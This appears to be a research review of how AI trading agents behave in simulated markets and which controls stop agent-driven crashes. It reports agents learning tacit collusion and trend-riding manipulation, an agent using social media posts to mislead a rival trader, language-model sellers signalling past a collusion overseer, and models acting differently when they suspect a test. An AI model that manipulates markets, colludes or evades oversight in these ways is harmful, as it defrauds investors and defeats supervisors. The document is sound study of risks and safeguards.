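In an invented example of the strategy, good news raises an asset's value from $100 to $102. The informed speculators all buy, pushing the price to $103. Trend-followers see the rise and buy too, which pushes the price to $106. The speculators sell to them as the price rises and as it starts to fall back to $102. Their profit comes from the losses of investors who bought near the top. The strategy is profitable because trend-followers place the orders that a manipulator needs from others. It also works in reverse, with selling that pushes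 the price below the asset's value.

This is closer to manipulation than the restraint in the first study, although the speculators place only real orders and spread no false information. It is also harder to sustain. The plan suits every speculator at $103, but once the price reaches $106, each wants to sell before the others. And when no large bubble forms, the others have little means of punishing a trader who deviated from the plan. The algorithms overcame both problems without communicating, using what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules, which are related to the punishment strategy in the first study but more elaborate.

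Goldstein reports that this price path differs from those produced by competitive trading and by algorithms that only react. In his slides for the European Central Bank, Goldstein (2026) describes the end of the bubble as a "crash-like reversal". But the result depends on strong feedback trading. Trend-followers who kept losing money might change their strategy or leave the market, and either would make the scheme less profitable.

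Manipulation by AI traders can also harm other AI traders. An abstract published by JOIM (2025), an investment management journal, describes simulations in which better-informed AI traders created local price bubbles and distorted what less-informed AI traders learned. This happened with different numbers of traders and amounts of buying power. A firm that keeps retraining its trading agent on recent market data could therefore be training it on prices that a rival has manipulated.

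### One trader with a reason to manipulate

Michael Wellman, a professor at the University of Michigan, is concerned about people who use AI to manipulate markets deliberately. "The prospect of supercharged manipulation is likely," he says in *AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*. In 2017, he and Xintong Wang added a spoofer to a simulated order book. The spoofer followed a fixed script, and it could move prices when other traders used the order book to predict them.

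In a 2023 experiment by Megan Shearer, Gabriel Rauterberg and Wellman, a trading agent used reinforcement learning to manipulate a benchmark calculated from the market's own trades. The agent held a position outside the market whose value depended on that benchmark. Shifting the benchmark reduced its trading profits, but it gained more than that on the outside position. A broker who saw only the trades might have taken it for an unsuccessful trader.

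Both experiments had a single manipulator, so they are not evidence that agents coordinate. Including the outside position in the 2023 trader's reward was enough to make it manipulate the benchmark without being told to. If many owners gave their agents similar outside positions, the agents could all push the benchmark in the same direction without learning to cooperate.

### From the simulation to a real market

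Training took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. An algorithm that traded once a second while the US stock market was open would need more than three years to complete 20 million periods and over 8,000 years to complete 50 billion. Learning to collude from scratch in a live market therefore looks implausible except at very high trading speeds. Real markets would also change during that time, whereas the simulated market draws asset values and noise from the same distributions throughout.

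Firms can avoid this delay by training algorithms in simulated markets, as hedge funds often do, according to Dou and colleagues. Their experiments each took at most six hours on a cluster with 400 processor cores. But the traders in those experiments learned together, while competing firms train theirs separately. Algorithms trained separately might not share the same price threshold, or might misinterpret each other's orders. Over-pruning is less sensitive to this problem, because two firms that each trained an algorithm in a noisy simulator could both end up with one that is too cautious.

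The traders are also very alike. Collusion persisted when Dou and colleagues varied the learning rate, including between traders, and when they replaced the market maker's pricing rule with a Q-learning algorithm, but all the speculators still used Q-learning. A rival with a different method could discover that large orders are profitable, and under over-pruning the other traders would not punish it for placing them. According to Knowledge at Wharton's account of an early version of the study, the shared bias comes from the common foundations on which developers build AI traders. More varied foundations would make it less likely that every trader makes the same mistake.

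In simulations with two to nine traders, the collusion score generally fell as the number of traders grew. But the score measures the share of the possible gain from collusion that traders achieve, and that possible gain grows with the number of traders. By the study's formulas, a perfect cartel of two would earn 12.5% more than two competing traders, while a perfect cartel of nine would earn 178% more than nine competing traders. A lower score with nine traders could therefore still mean a larger loss for everyone else.

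No new competitor can enter during a run. In the $112 example, a third informed trader who bought 300 shares alongside a two-member cartel would raise the price to $109 and cut each member's profit from $1,800 to $900, the same as each would earn if all three competed. Entry is a strong check on collusion where the necessary information and technology are easy to obtain, but a weak one where only a few firms have them.

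The model has no surveillance or fines. A fine would lower the profit in the Q-learning formula, so an algorithm could learn to avoid whatever led to it. This would work only if fines came often enough, and soon enough after the trades, for the algorithm to link the two. Under price-trigger collusion, a supervisor would see only orders that were smaller than they should be, which would be hard to recognise without the traders' information about the asset.

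Goldstein is less worried about the gap between the laboratory and the market. He argues that people may behave differently in an experiment, but algorithms are unlikely to because "they do not know the difference between the two". He concludes that the results are quite credible as evidence about real markets. He is right about the first point for Q-learning, since being watched by a researcher does not change an algorithm's Q-values.

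The larger difficulty is whether the simulated market resembles a real one, since the results of his own study depended on how the market was set up. Changing the amount of noise replaced one mechanism with another, and removing a single price from the state ended collusion in a quiet market. Older experiments with far simpler traders also point to the importance of market rules. Aldridge's survey of market design describes traders that bid at random, except that they could not trade at a loss, and still achieved efficiency close to that of human traders, mostly because of the market's rules.

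Goldstein was more cautious about the early version of the collusion study, telling Knowledge at Wharton that it "brings to light one potential adverse effect". That is still a fair description of the evidence. A supervisor could test for this effect more directly by running firms' actual algorithms against each other in a simulator fitted to a particular market, then forcing one to trade more aggressively. If the others punished it, the supervisor would have found price-trigger collusion. If they did nothing and it kept earning more, over-pruning would be the more likely explanation.

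## Laboratory markets populated by language-model traders

Unlike the Q-learning traders in the simulations by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, language-model traders can read commentary, write to their rivals and take instructions from an owner. In experiments they often charge high prices, but they seldom punish a rival that undercuts them, and cartels depend on that punishment. There is better evidence that they make similar trades when they read the same information, which steadies a market if the information is true and destabilises it if it is false.

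### Sellers that can message each other

Research on collusion between language models largely began with a 2024 paper by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, in which GPT-4 set prices for competing firms. According to a survey by Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, the models soon charged more than the competitive price, and small changes in the wording of their prompts raised or lowered prices.

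*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied collusion in a market more like an exchange. In a double auction, buyers and sellers both post prices, and a trade happens when a buyer offers at least as much as a seller asks. Five language-model buyers and five language-model sellers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, and each agent could trade one lot per round. The researchers took the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. They told sellers to earn as much as possible and did not suggest cooperating, but in most versions of the experiment each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers.

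| Condition (GPT-4.1 sellers) | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and an overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, an overseer and pressure | $96.16 | $450 |

Messages raised the sellers' asking prices and made them more alike. Another model, which read the sellers' private reasoning but not their messages, also found more attempts to coordinate in the sessions with messages. But the sellers didn't profit. The prices and profits imply roughly 43 trades per session with messages and 79 without, out of a possible 150, so sellers who held out for higher prices often found no buyer. There were only ten sessions of each kind, and their margins of error overlap for both price and profit.

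The overseer was a model that scored the messages for collusion. Sellers knew about it, and their prompt warned that colluders would lose their trading licences. Once the overseer gave the highest score, sellers could send no more than five characters at a time. The average price fell by about $4, although some sellers kept signalling with a single character, such as a downward arrow. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the shorter messages.

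Pressure from the chief executive had a much larger effect. The chief executive told each seller in a message that management was tracking the average price of its trades and would decommission it if its margins were not healthy. Prices rose to about $96, and adding the overseer lowered them by only ten cents. But an agent that never thought about its rivals would also ask for more if its survival depended on its average price. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the pressure may have made sellers reluctant to lower prices even if they were not colluding.

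The $90 benchmark is also questionable. With five identical buyers and five identical sellers, all ten are willing to trade at any price between $80 and $100, so standard theory does not specifically predict the midpoint. The comparisons between conditions are still informative, but an average of $90.52 is not by itself a sign of collusion.

### High prices without a cartel

A market of language models may miss the competitive price even without collusion. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats a 1962 experiment by the economist Vernon Smith, with language models as the traders. In Smith's experiment, human traders who knew only their own price limits gradually found the competitive price. The new version had 11 buyers and 11 sellers, with limits for which theory predicts six trades per round at $2.00. The table gives the results for the fifth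 and last round, averaged over ten runs for each model. Price dispersion measures how far trade prices differed from $2.00, as a percentage of that price.

| Traders | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith's experiment) | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% | Not given |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% | 72% |
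| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% | 67% |

The smallest model did best. Agents usually improved on the last offer by one cent, and GPT-5.4 agents waited until the gap between buyers' and sellers' offers had almost closed, so many rounds ended before they traded. Agrawal and colleagues had treated one-cent price cuts as a possible signal between colluding sellers. Struski and colleagues saw the same small steps throughout their markets and warn against treating them, or high prices, as proof of collusion.

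A better test is to make one trader stop cooperating and see how the other responds. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running simulated market in which two agents set prices. In the copy, they forced one agent to cut its price by 10% for a single period, then compared the other agent's next price in the two versions. Suppose both agents charge 1.81 and the forced cut takes one to 1.63. If the rival also moves to 1.63, its response is 1, and if it ignores the cut, its response is 0. A rival that cared only about its current profit would follow part of the way, with a response of 0.29 to 0.44. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as enforcement only when it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the agent that makes it.

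They trained a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning against different rivals, and then paired each trained model with a copy of itself.

| Rival during training | What the model learned | Profit when paired with a copy (competition = 1) | Response to a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | Add a fixed amount to its cost | About 1 | 0 |
| A rival that copies the model's last price | Keep prices high | 1.50 | 0 |
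| A rival that often undercuts | Match the rival's last price | 1.49 | 1 |

The last two pairs had the same prices and almost the same profits, but their prices stayed high for different reasons. The model that had trained against a copying rival kept its price high only because it had learned that cuts did not pay. Neither member of that pair would have responded to a cut, so a 10% cut was in fact profitable. The model that had trained against an undercutting rival did respond, and the cut lost money. Even this enforcement was weak, since it appeared in four of nine training runs and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

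None of the language models learned unaided to wage a price war, which would have deterred the undercutting rival. In each of the nine runs, the model tried one only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies, too rarely to learn from it. Q-learning algorithms, which try every price, learned to wage price wars in 49 of 50 runs, but needed thirty times as much experience. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the language model learned to wage them, but mostly in the situations where they had been forced.

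Tran and Yu also placed models in a version of Kyle's market, where informed traders' orders are mixed with random ones. One trained pair earned about 15% more than competing traders would, at least as much as a perfect cartel of two. Each trader ordered a quantity equal to the asset value printed in the prompt. Neither reacted when the other traded more aggressively, and the model traded the same way when it was alone, so the profit was high only because this rule happened to suit the market's settings.

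Models that had not been trained for these markets rarely punished other agents. In the trading market, none did unless its prompt told it to. In the pricing market, only GPT-5.2 did, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. What the agents wrote was a poor guide to what they did. When Qwen3-8B traders could exchange messages, about 80% of the messages proposed acting together, but none contained a threat, and no trader responded when another stopped cooperating. An overseer that reads messages could therefore flag traders that would never enforce an agreement, and could also miss real coordination. Ren and colleagues describe research in which the model that described its own reasoning most faithfully still kept prices above the competitive level.

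These results do not rule out collusion by stronger models. Tran and Yu trained models with at most four billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models have, and a one-period test could miss a strategy that punishes only repeated cheating. The survey by Ren and colleagues also cites an experiment in which software that automatically rewrote agents' prompts produced stable collusion near the monopoly price, and the strategy carried over to new markets. A firm that tunes its prompts for profit might produce similar collusion unintentionally.

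As with Q-learning traders, the right remedy depends on why prices are high. If nobody retaliates against price cuts, a competitor with different software can undercut the others and keep the gain, so making it easier to enter the market may be enough. If every firm uses the same model and that model matches price cuts, a newcomer gains less from undercutting.

### A self-learning trader with a social media account

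The agents in these auctions could write only to each other. Two 2025 papers by David Byrd, a computer scientist at Bowdoin College, describe a trading agent that had an audience: *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents* and *The Accidental Pump and Dump*. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation*, a self-learning trader chose two numbers about every 30 seconds. One set how many shares to buy or sell. The other, between −1 and 1, was converted into a description such as "extremely negative", and a language model wrote a social media post in that mood.

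A second trader read a sample of recent posts about once a minute, classified each as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood. Both traded in a simulator that replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities over five days. The self-learning trader's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it was not told what its second number did.

The trader made an average of about $533 a day with its posts switched off and $803 with them on, an increase of 50%. It did better with posts in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader had learned to use the posts to push the other trader into helpful trades. The trading algorithm could not write the posts itself. A language model wrote them, without knowing what the trader owned.

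The size of the gain is less certain. Daily profits varied widely, with a standard deviation above $1,300 for seven of the nine securities. Byrd also measured them on the same hour of data that the trader had learned from. When he tested the trader alone on later data, its profit averaged only about $20. The second trader's average loss grew by less than $3 a day, so most of the extra $270 must have come from the replayed orders. Those orders were fixed, whereas real traders would have reacted to the changed prices and perhaps learned to ignore the posts.

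The experiment had one manipulator and one easily misled follower, so it is evidence of learned manipulation, not collusion. But it suggests how one agent could influence many others that read the same feed, without their cooperation.

### When acting alike helps and when it does harm

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested how similarly language models trade. They gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios, which varied how far the price was from the asset's true value, how it had been moving and what analysts thought. Some similarity is harmless, since any sensible trader buys a clearly underpriced asset. The researchers therefore removed the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value, and measured how closely the rest matched across models.

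Models that scored higher on general tests of ability matched each other more closely. Coming from the same company made no significant difference. Spreading trades across several AI suppliers may therefore add less variety than it appears to, at least if every supplier offers an advanced model. The 21 pairs of models are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because they all come from the same seven models. Weaker models may also answer more erratically, which would make them look less alike even if they had the same tendencies.

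The danger in shared tendencies is that they don't cancel out. If N agents trade, the variance of their average unexplained trade is:

variance = (1 − ρ) × σ² ÷ N + ρ × σ²

Here σ² is the variance for one agent and ρ is the average correlation between agents. Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. Ross and colleagues measured a σ² of about 0.021 and a floor, ρ × σ², of 0.010, which makes ρ nearly 0.5. Ten such agents have a variance of about 0.011 and a thousand have 0.010, whereas a thousand independent agents would have 0.00002. By this measure, a crowd of any size is about as diverse as two independent traders, which is close to the prediction-market measurement that Wang and Saxena cite.

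In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues built a market for one asset whose true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. They gradually replaced traders who placed random orders with copies of one language model. Every model received an estimate of the asset's value, and when that estimate was sound, prices became more accurate as language models replaced random traders. With no random traders left, the price was on average 1.3 to 2.1 away from the true value, depending on which model was used.

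The researchers then added eight comments to every agent's prompt in every round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With these comments, each additional language-model trader made the price less accurate. In markets with no random traders, the average error was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% for all three models with neutral comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

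The comments misinformed the agents and also included instructions to trade on the lower estimate. The market had no better-informed traders who could profit by correcting the price. Nothing ever contradicted the false story either, whereas a real rumour rarely goes unchallenged for so long.

The claim that better models create more risk combines two separate results. The first experiment found that more capable models were more alike, and the second found that identical copies make mistakes together when the same false information misleads them. Ross and colleagues did not run markets that differed only in how similar the agents were. The second result is better supported, and it matters for any news-driven strategy, whatever the model's ability.

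### Why other experiments find less herding

Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, reached a more reassuring result in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals, but replaced the people with four language models and averaged the results. Participants traded one after another. Each received a private clue about whether an asset's value was high or low, and could see what earlier participants had done.

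The models based their decisions on their own clue 61–97% of the time, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. In 0–9% of decisions, they disregarded their clue because of what others had done, compared with about 20% for people. When they disregarded it, they traded against the trend.

Traders can sometimes profit by following the crowd instead of their own clue. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time, two earlier traders bought because their clues suggested a high value, and yours suggests a low one. Together, the three clues imply a 70% chance that the value is high, so buying is the better choice if the price has not yet adjusted. The models tended not to follow the crowd in such cases. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models did disregard their own clue when that was the better choice, although they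 still tended to avoid herding. The researchers see this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm would probably do, so the results without it may understate herding by professional systems.

The wording of the clues also mattered. The models behaved much as before when green stood for good news and red for bad, but they made very few rational decisions when the researchers swapped the colours.

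A third experiment compared language models with Q-learning. In *Ex Machina*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues had both kinds of agent invest in a simulated mutual fund and decide whether to withdraw early. Withdrawals force the fund to sell assets at a loss, which hurts those who stay, so each investor's best choice depends partly on what the others do. Both kinds of agent withdrew when the fund's investments were weak and stayed when they were strong. They differed in three other situations:

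- When the fund's condition was middling, staying made sense only if the others stayed. Q-learning investors settled on a common cut-off. Language models with identical prompts formed different beliefs about each other, so some withdrew and others stayed.
- When the investments could default, Q-learning investors withdrew too often, even if the fund was strong. A few bad losses put them off staying, much as over-pruning puts Q-learning traders off large orders. Language models weighed the average outcome and were largely unaffected.
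- When each investor saw a slightly different signal of the fund's condition, the language models became more predictable and followed the cut-off that theory predicts. Each signal was also a clue to what the others were seeing.

These studies seem to disagree about whether language models act alike, but they measured different things.

| Study | Decision | Information | Meaning of acting alike |
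|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues | How much to buy or sell | The same for every agent | Similar trades, after removing the response to a wrong price |
| Hansen and Lee | Whether to buy, sell or do nothing | A private clue and other agents' trades | Setting aside one's own clue because of what others did |
| Anand and colleagues | Whether to withdraw or stay | The same for all, or slightly different signals | Making the same choice as the other investors |

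If 100 agents read the same false report and all sold, they would count as highly correlated in the experiment by Ross and colleagues. They would not have herded under Hansen and Lee's definition, because each followed its own information and ignored the others. Hansen and Lee say that their definition is narrower than the one used in most discussions of AI, and that they did not study what happens when everyone relies on similar models. A model that trusts its own information is therefore less prone to copying other traders, but this offers no protection when everyone's information comes from the same source.

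The task explains much of the remaining difference. In the experiment by Ross and colleagues, the prompt pointed towards an answer, and the models found it or were misled together. The case of the middling mutual fund had no single right answer, so copies of one model could reason sensibly and still disagree. The source of the information matters too. Ren and colleagues cite a study in which models largely copied the analyst rating in a report, even when it was fake. They note that nobody has tested which behaviour dominates in live markets.

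The evidence of correlated trading is strongest when shared information points clearly in one direction. This case most closely resembles the situation of AI agents that trade on news.

### How much depends on the model

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, put 15 language models through the same laboratory market, again one that researchers had previously run with people. Six agents predict the price of an asset for 50 periods and earn more the closer they get. The asset pays 3 per period and the interest rate is 5%, so it is worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. Its market price depends on what the agents expect:

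price = (average prediction + 3) ÷ 1.05

The asset is worth 60, and the price is 60 if every trader predicts that. If they all predict 100, the price is 98, so a shared error moves the price almost to the predicted level. The researchers counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the asset's value, for at least three periods.

In markets where all six agents used the same model, the results were:

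| Traders | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|
| People | 83% |
| o3-mini, o3, Qwen3-14B, OLMO-Think | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| The other ten models, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash | 0% |

Gemini 3 Flash predicted exactly 60 every time. The researchers think bubbles need a model of middling ability, good enough to project an accelerating trend but not good enough to settle on the asset's true value. The model must also make bold forecasts. When they switched off Qwen3-14B's step-by-step reasoning, its bubbles disappeared.

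Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles in an experiment by Saxena and colleagues. Their market had six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, even though every run had the same models and rules. Some came after 25 calm periods. A supervisor who tested each model separately could not have predicted whether or when a bubble would form in a given run.

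Adding a stronger model did not reliably stabilize the market. When one Gemini 3 Flash agent joined five Qwen3-14B agents, it first predicted 60, then inferred the others' forecasting method and followed the trend. It earned about 536 per period while they averaged 388, and bubbles formed and burst slightly faster than in a market of six Qwen3-14B agents. GPT-5 Mini also moved away from its forecast of 60, but more cautiously. It earned 320, and bubbles took longer to form.

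The strategy resembles that of the planning algorithms that ride a trend in Dou's simulations, but Gemini 3 Flash was not manipulating anyone. The experiment rewarded accurate forecasts, so an agent earned more by predicting the bubble than by resisting it. In a real market, a trader who knew that the asset was worth 60 could sell it short at 300, which might end the bubble sooner. Still, the experiment shows that a model's behaviour among copies of itself may be a poor guide to how it behaves among other models.

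### What central banks plan to test

Two innovation centres of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, are working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank on *Project Logos* (BIS, 2026). The project will place language-model agents in a simulated financial market as portfolio managers and compare their decisions with those of managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to see how the agents interpret information, divide their capital and respond to constraints over time, and which conditions make decisions more or less correlated.

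As of June 2026 the project was still under way, and BIS had announced its aims but no findings. It focuses on portfolio managers, so it is more relevant to herding than to market makers that keep their spreads wide. The conflicting experiments suggest that it should vary, one at a time, whether agents receive the same information, whether that information is true, and whether they use the same model. This would show whether using models from different suppliers itself protects a market.

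Some language models behave differently when they suspect a test, which weakens any inference from the laboratory to live trading. Goldstein's argument that algorithms cannot tell an experiment from a real market therefore does not extend to all language models. Evidence from live markets would help, but Ren and colleagues found no study that had applied the standard measures of herding to live trading by AI agents.

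## A simulated crash set off by false news, and the controls that stopped it

Laboratory experiments suggest that language-model traders sell together when they read the same false report, but the experiments don't show how far this would move a price or what would stop it. Wang and Saxena studied both questions in a simulated market. One fake headline crashed the market in every run with 400 agents. A rule that froze the agents' orders after a sharp fall prevented the crash, while the pause that US exchanges apply to single stocks never started. The market was small and simple, so the study is better evidence of how such a crash happens than of how many agents it would take.

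### What published designs leave out

Wang and Saxena first reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents, selected from 127 papers. Two reviewers scored each design against the same checklist of controls. No paper describes a way to halt trading without calling the language model, which is usually the slowest part of the system. If language models also manage the risk, as in TradingAgents, their debate may still be running minutes after a price has collapsed. Fourteen of the 15 designs trade on news, but none both records where a report came from and waits for a second source to confirm it.

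Seven of the designs have an official code release, and none enforces a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. In TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, the model writes a stop-loss price in its report, but no code acts on it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but its code contains neither. FinMem's developers have disabled the instructions for its cautious mode.

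The seven releases are research prototypes, and none can send an order to a broker. Anyone who adds that connection could add limits too, and the broker has its own checks. A paper may also omit a control that a running system has. The review is therefore a much better guide to what people get when they copy a published design than to the agents that banks or Robinhood's customers use.

### Two hoaxes that moved real markets

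In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old former employee of the press release distributor Internet Wire, planted a fake release about Emulex, a Californian technology company. According to the SEC's *Mark Simeon Jakob* (2001), the release falsely claimed that the chief executive had resigned, Emulex would restate its earnings and the SEC was investigating. The SEC (2000) filed a complaint against Jakob six days after the hoax, and he pleaded guilty to securities and wire fraud that December.

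Several news organisations republished the release on 25 August. Over the next 16 minutes, traders exchanged 2.3 million shares and the price fell from $103.94 to $43.00, according to a later SEC litigation notice, *Christopher Wolf*. Nasdaq halted trading, and after the hoax was exposed the price recovered to close at $105.75. An investor who sold 300 shares at the bottom received $12,900 for shares that were worth $31,725 at the close.

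The second hoax, on 23 April 2013, was over even faster. Hackers took control of the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07 p.m. that two explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. The main US share indexes fell by about 1% within minutes, as KQED reported. Reuters estimated that the fall wiped $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. The Associated Press (2013) issued a correction at 1:12 p.m., and share prices quickly recovered. The false message never appeared on the agency's news wire, according to DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic*.

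### How three models reacted to false news

Wang and Saxena asked GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash to manage a position of 300 shares. In each call, they gave the model the stock's recent prices and the position's profit or loss so far, and asked for one order. Half of the calls also included an unsourced headline saying that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. They tested 108 situations three times with each model, then replayed four real hoaxes with small changes.

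| False item | Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented headline about an SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | Almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | Almost never | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold on the invented headline, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares. Luna held its shares in 318 of 324 decisions on the Associated Press and Pentagon items, usually replying that the report needed confirmation. But it sold every time on the Emulex release, which looked like an ordinary company announcement.

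Gemini's answers to the 2013 tweet suggest that a model can pass such a test by remembering the hoax, which would not protect it against new false news. The replay replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President". With the original name, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and most of its other answers mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax.

Luna and DeepSeek still sold in most cases when the invented headline instead reported a lower profit forecast or the chief executive's resignation. They also usually sold when the prompt imitated a design with several roles, in which a risk manager urged the trader to protect its capital.

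Without a headline, the models behaved differently from each other. Luna never traded. When its position was already losing money, DeepSeek often sold after large falls, including in 89% of cases after a 6% drop. Gemini sometimes bought after a fall and sometimes sold. A model that sells into a falling price can deepen a crash that began elsewhere.

The test did not include people, so it cannot show whether the models are more likely than human traders to act on false news. Many investors sold Emulex shares in 2000 after a fake press release. The models also had to answer at once and could not look for a second report, though a deployed agent might be able to.

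### Why a few hundred agents were enough

The simulated market trades one asset for an hour, in steps of one second. The asset is always worth $100. Price impact is the same as in the earlier worked example: $0.0004 a share when the market is calm, and more when it is volatile. Value traders pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar that the price is too low, they buy 80 shares a second. The price stops falling when they buy as fast as others sell, so:

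fall in dollars = shares sold per second ÷ 80

Wang and Saxena used two large sellers for comparison. The first sells 120,000 shares over 600 seconds, or 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50 according to the formula. In the simulation, the deepest fall averaged 2.6%. The second sells 220,000 shares over 300 seconds, or 733 a second, to imitate the size of the US flash crash of 2010. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated fall was 9.2%.

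The agents make their decisions as the three models did in the earlier test. Each manages 300 shares for one investor and decides once every 240 seconds, at its own point in the cycle. The fake headline about the SEC reaches 14 in 15 of them, matching the share of published designs that read news. If all of those agents sell within one cycle, the same formula gives:

| Sellers | Shares sold | Time | Shares per second | Fall expected from steady selling | Result in the simulation |
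|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large seller | 120,000 | 600 s | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| 2010-sized seller | 220,000 | 300 s | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 200 agents | 56,000 | 240 s | 233 | $2.92 | At least 5% in about 92% of runs |
| 400 agents | 112,000 | 240 s | 467 | $5.83 | About 9.6% |

The 400 agents sell slightly fewer shares than the first large seller but more than twice as fast, so the value traders can't keep up until the price is much lower. This explains a fall of nearly $6 but not one of more than $9.

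The rest probably comes from the size of each order. A large seller spreads its sales evenly over time, while each agent sells 300 shares at once. One such order lowers the price by 12 cents in a calm market and by up to 60 cents in a volatile one. When several arrive within a few seconds, the price drops well below where steady selling would take it before the value traders catch up.

Two variations of the simulation support this explanation. With 200 DeepSeek agents, splitting each sale into four orders prevented every crash, and so did holding the price impact constant instead of letting it grow with volatility. Neither change prevented crashes with 400 agents, as the formula predicts. Even if those agents sold evenly, the price would fall by $5.83, and the researchers counted any fall of 5% or more as a crash.

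Without agents, the headline lowered the price by only 0.1%. With DeepSeek agents, it caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 30% with 150 and 92% with 200. With 300 or more agents, every run crashed with all three models. The price recovered within minutes, but investors whose agents had sold near the bottom did not get their money back. In the runs with 400 agents, investors ended up with 5.2% less on average than if they had held their shares. An attacker who had sold the stock short before publishing the headline would have profited.

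A quick denial might not help much. In a typical run, the agents' orders began to arrive about four minutes after the headline and continued for another four. The Associated Press corrected its tweet in five minutes. With a correction that fast, most of the orders would still reach the market after it, unless something cancelled them or made the agents check the news again.

Agents could also cause a crash without false news. When the first large seller pushed the price down by 2.6%, DeepSeek agents started to lose money and sold too. With 300 of them, this turned a modest fall into a crash in 94% of runs. With 400, the 2010-sized crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. When the agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the same crash reached 35.9% because they sold more before the price could recover. Luna agents, which ignored price changes, did not deepen either fall.

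### The controls, one at a time

Wang and Saxena then tested the controls that the published designs lack, along with a simplified version of Limit Up-Limit Down. The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Large seller | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
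| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three together | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down alone | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

The automatic freeze blocks the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute. A simple rule triggers it, without any call to the language model. It was the only control that worked on its own against all three shocks, because it responds to the price, whatever the agents' reasons for selling. It could not undo the sales that had triggered it, so the headline still lowered the price by 1.1%.

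The loss limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, about $900. They use the broker's prices, which false text cannot change. They worked well when the price fell first and the agents reacted. They were weaker against the false headline, because agents sold before they had lost anything. With the limits in place, 6% of the headline runs still crashed.

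Source corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. This removed the effect of the fake headline but had no effect on the other two shocks, in which the agents were reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly all agents. When it failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs, much as it did with 200 unprotected agents. Adding the freeze and the loss limits prevented all of those crashes.

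The two historical hoaxes show that the choice of second source matters. Several news organisations republished the Emulex release, so an agent that only counted outlets would have treated it as confirmed. Checking with the company might have exposed the lie. An agent that checked the 2013 tweet against the Associated Press's own news wire would have found no matching report. Wang and Saxena warn that checking only the name of the source would probably have let through all four hoaxes they replayed.

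Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of the 300 headline runs. In the simulation, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes, and trading pauses if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The agents sold over about four minutes, so the average fell too, which lowered the limit. At an average of $97, for example, the lower limit is $92.15. The price could therefore fall by 8.2% without a pause. In the 2010-sized crash, the rule paused trading about twice per run, but the agents still deepened the crash to 12.9%.

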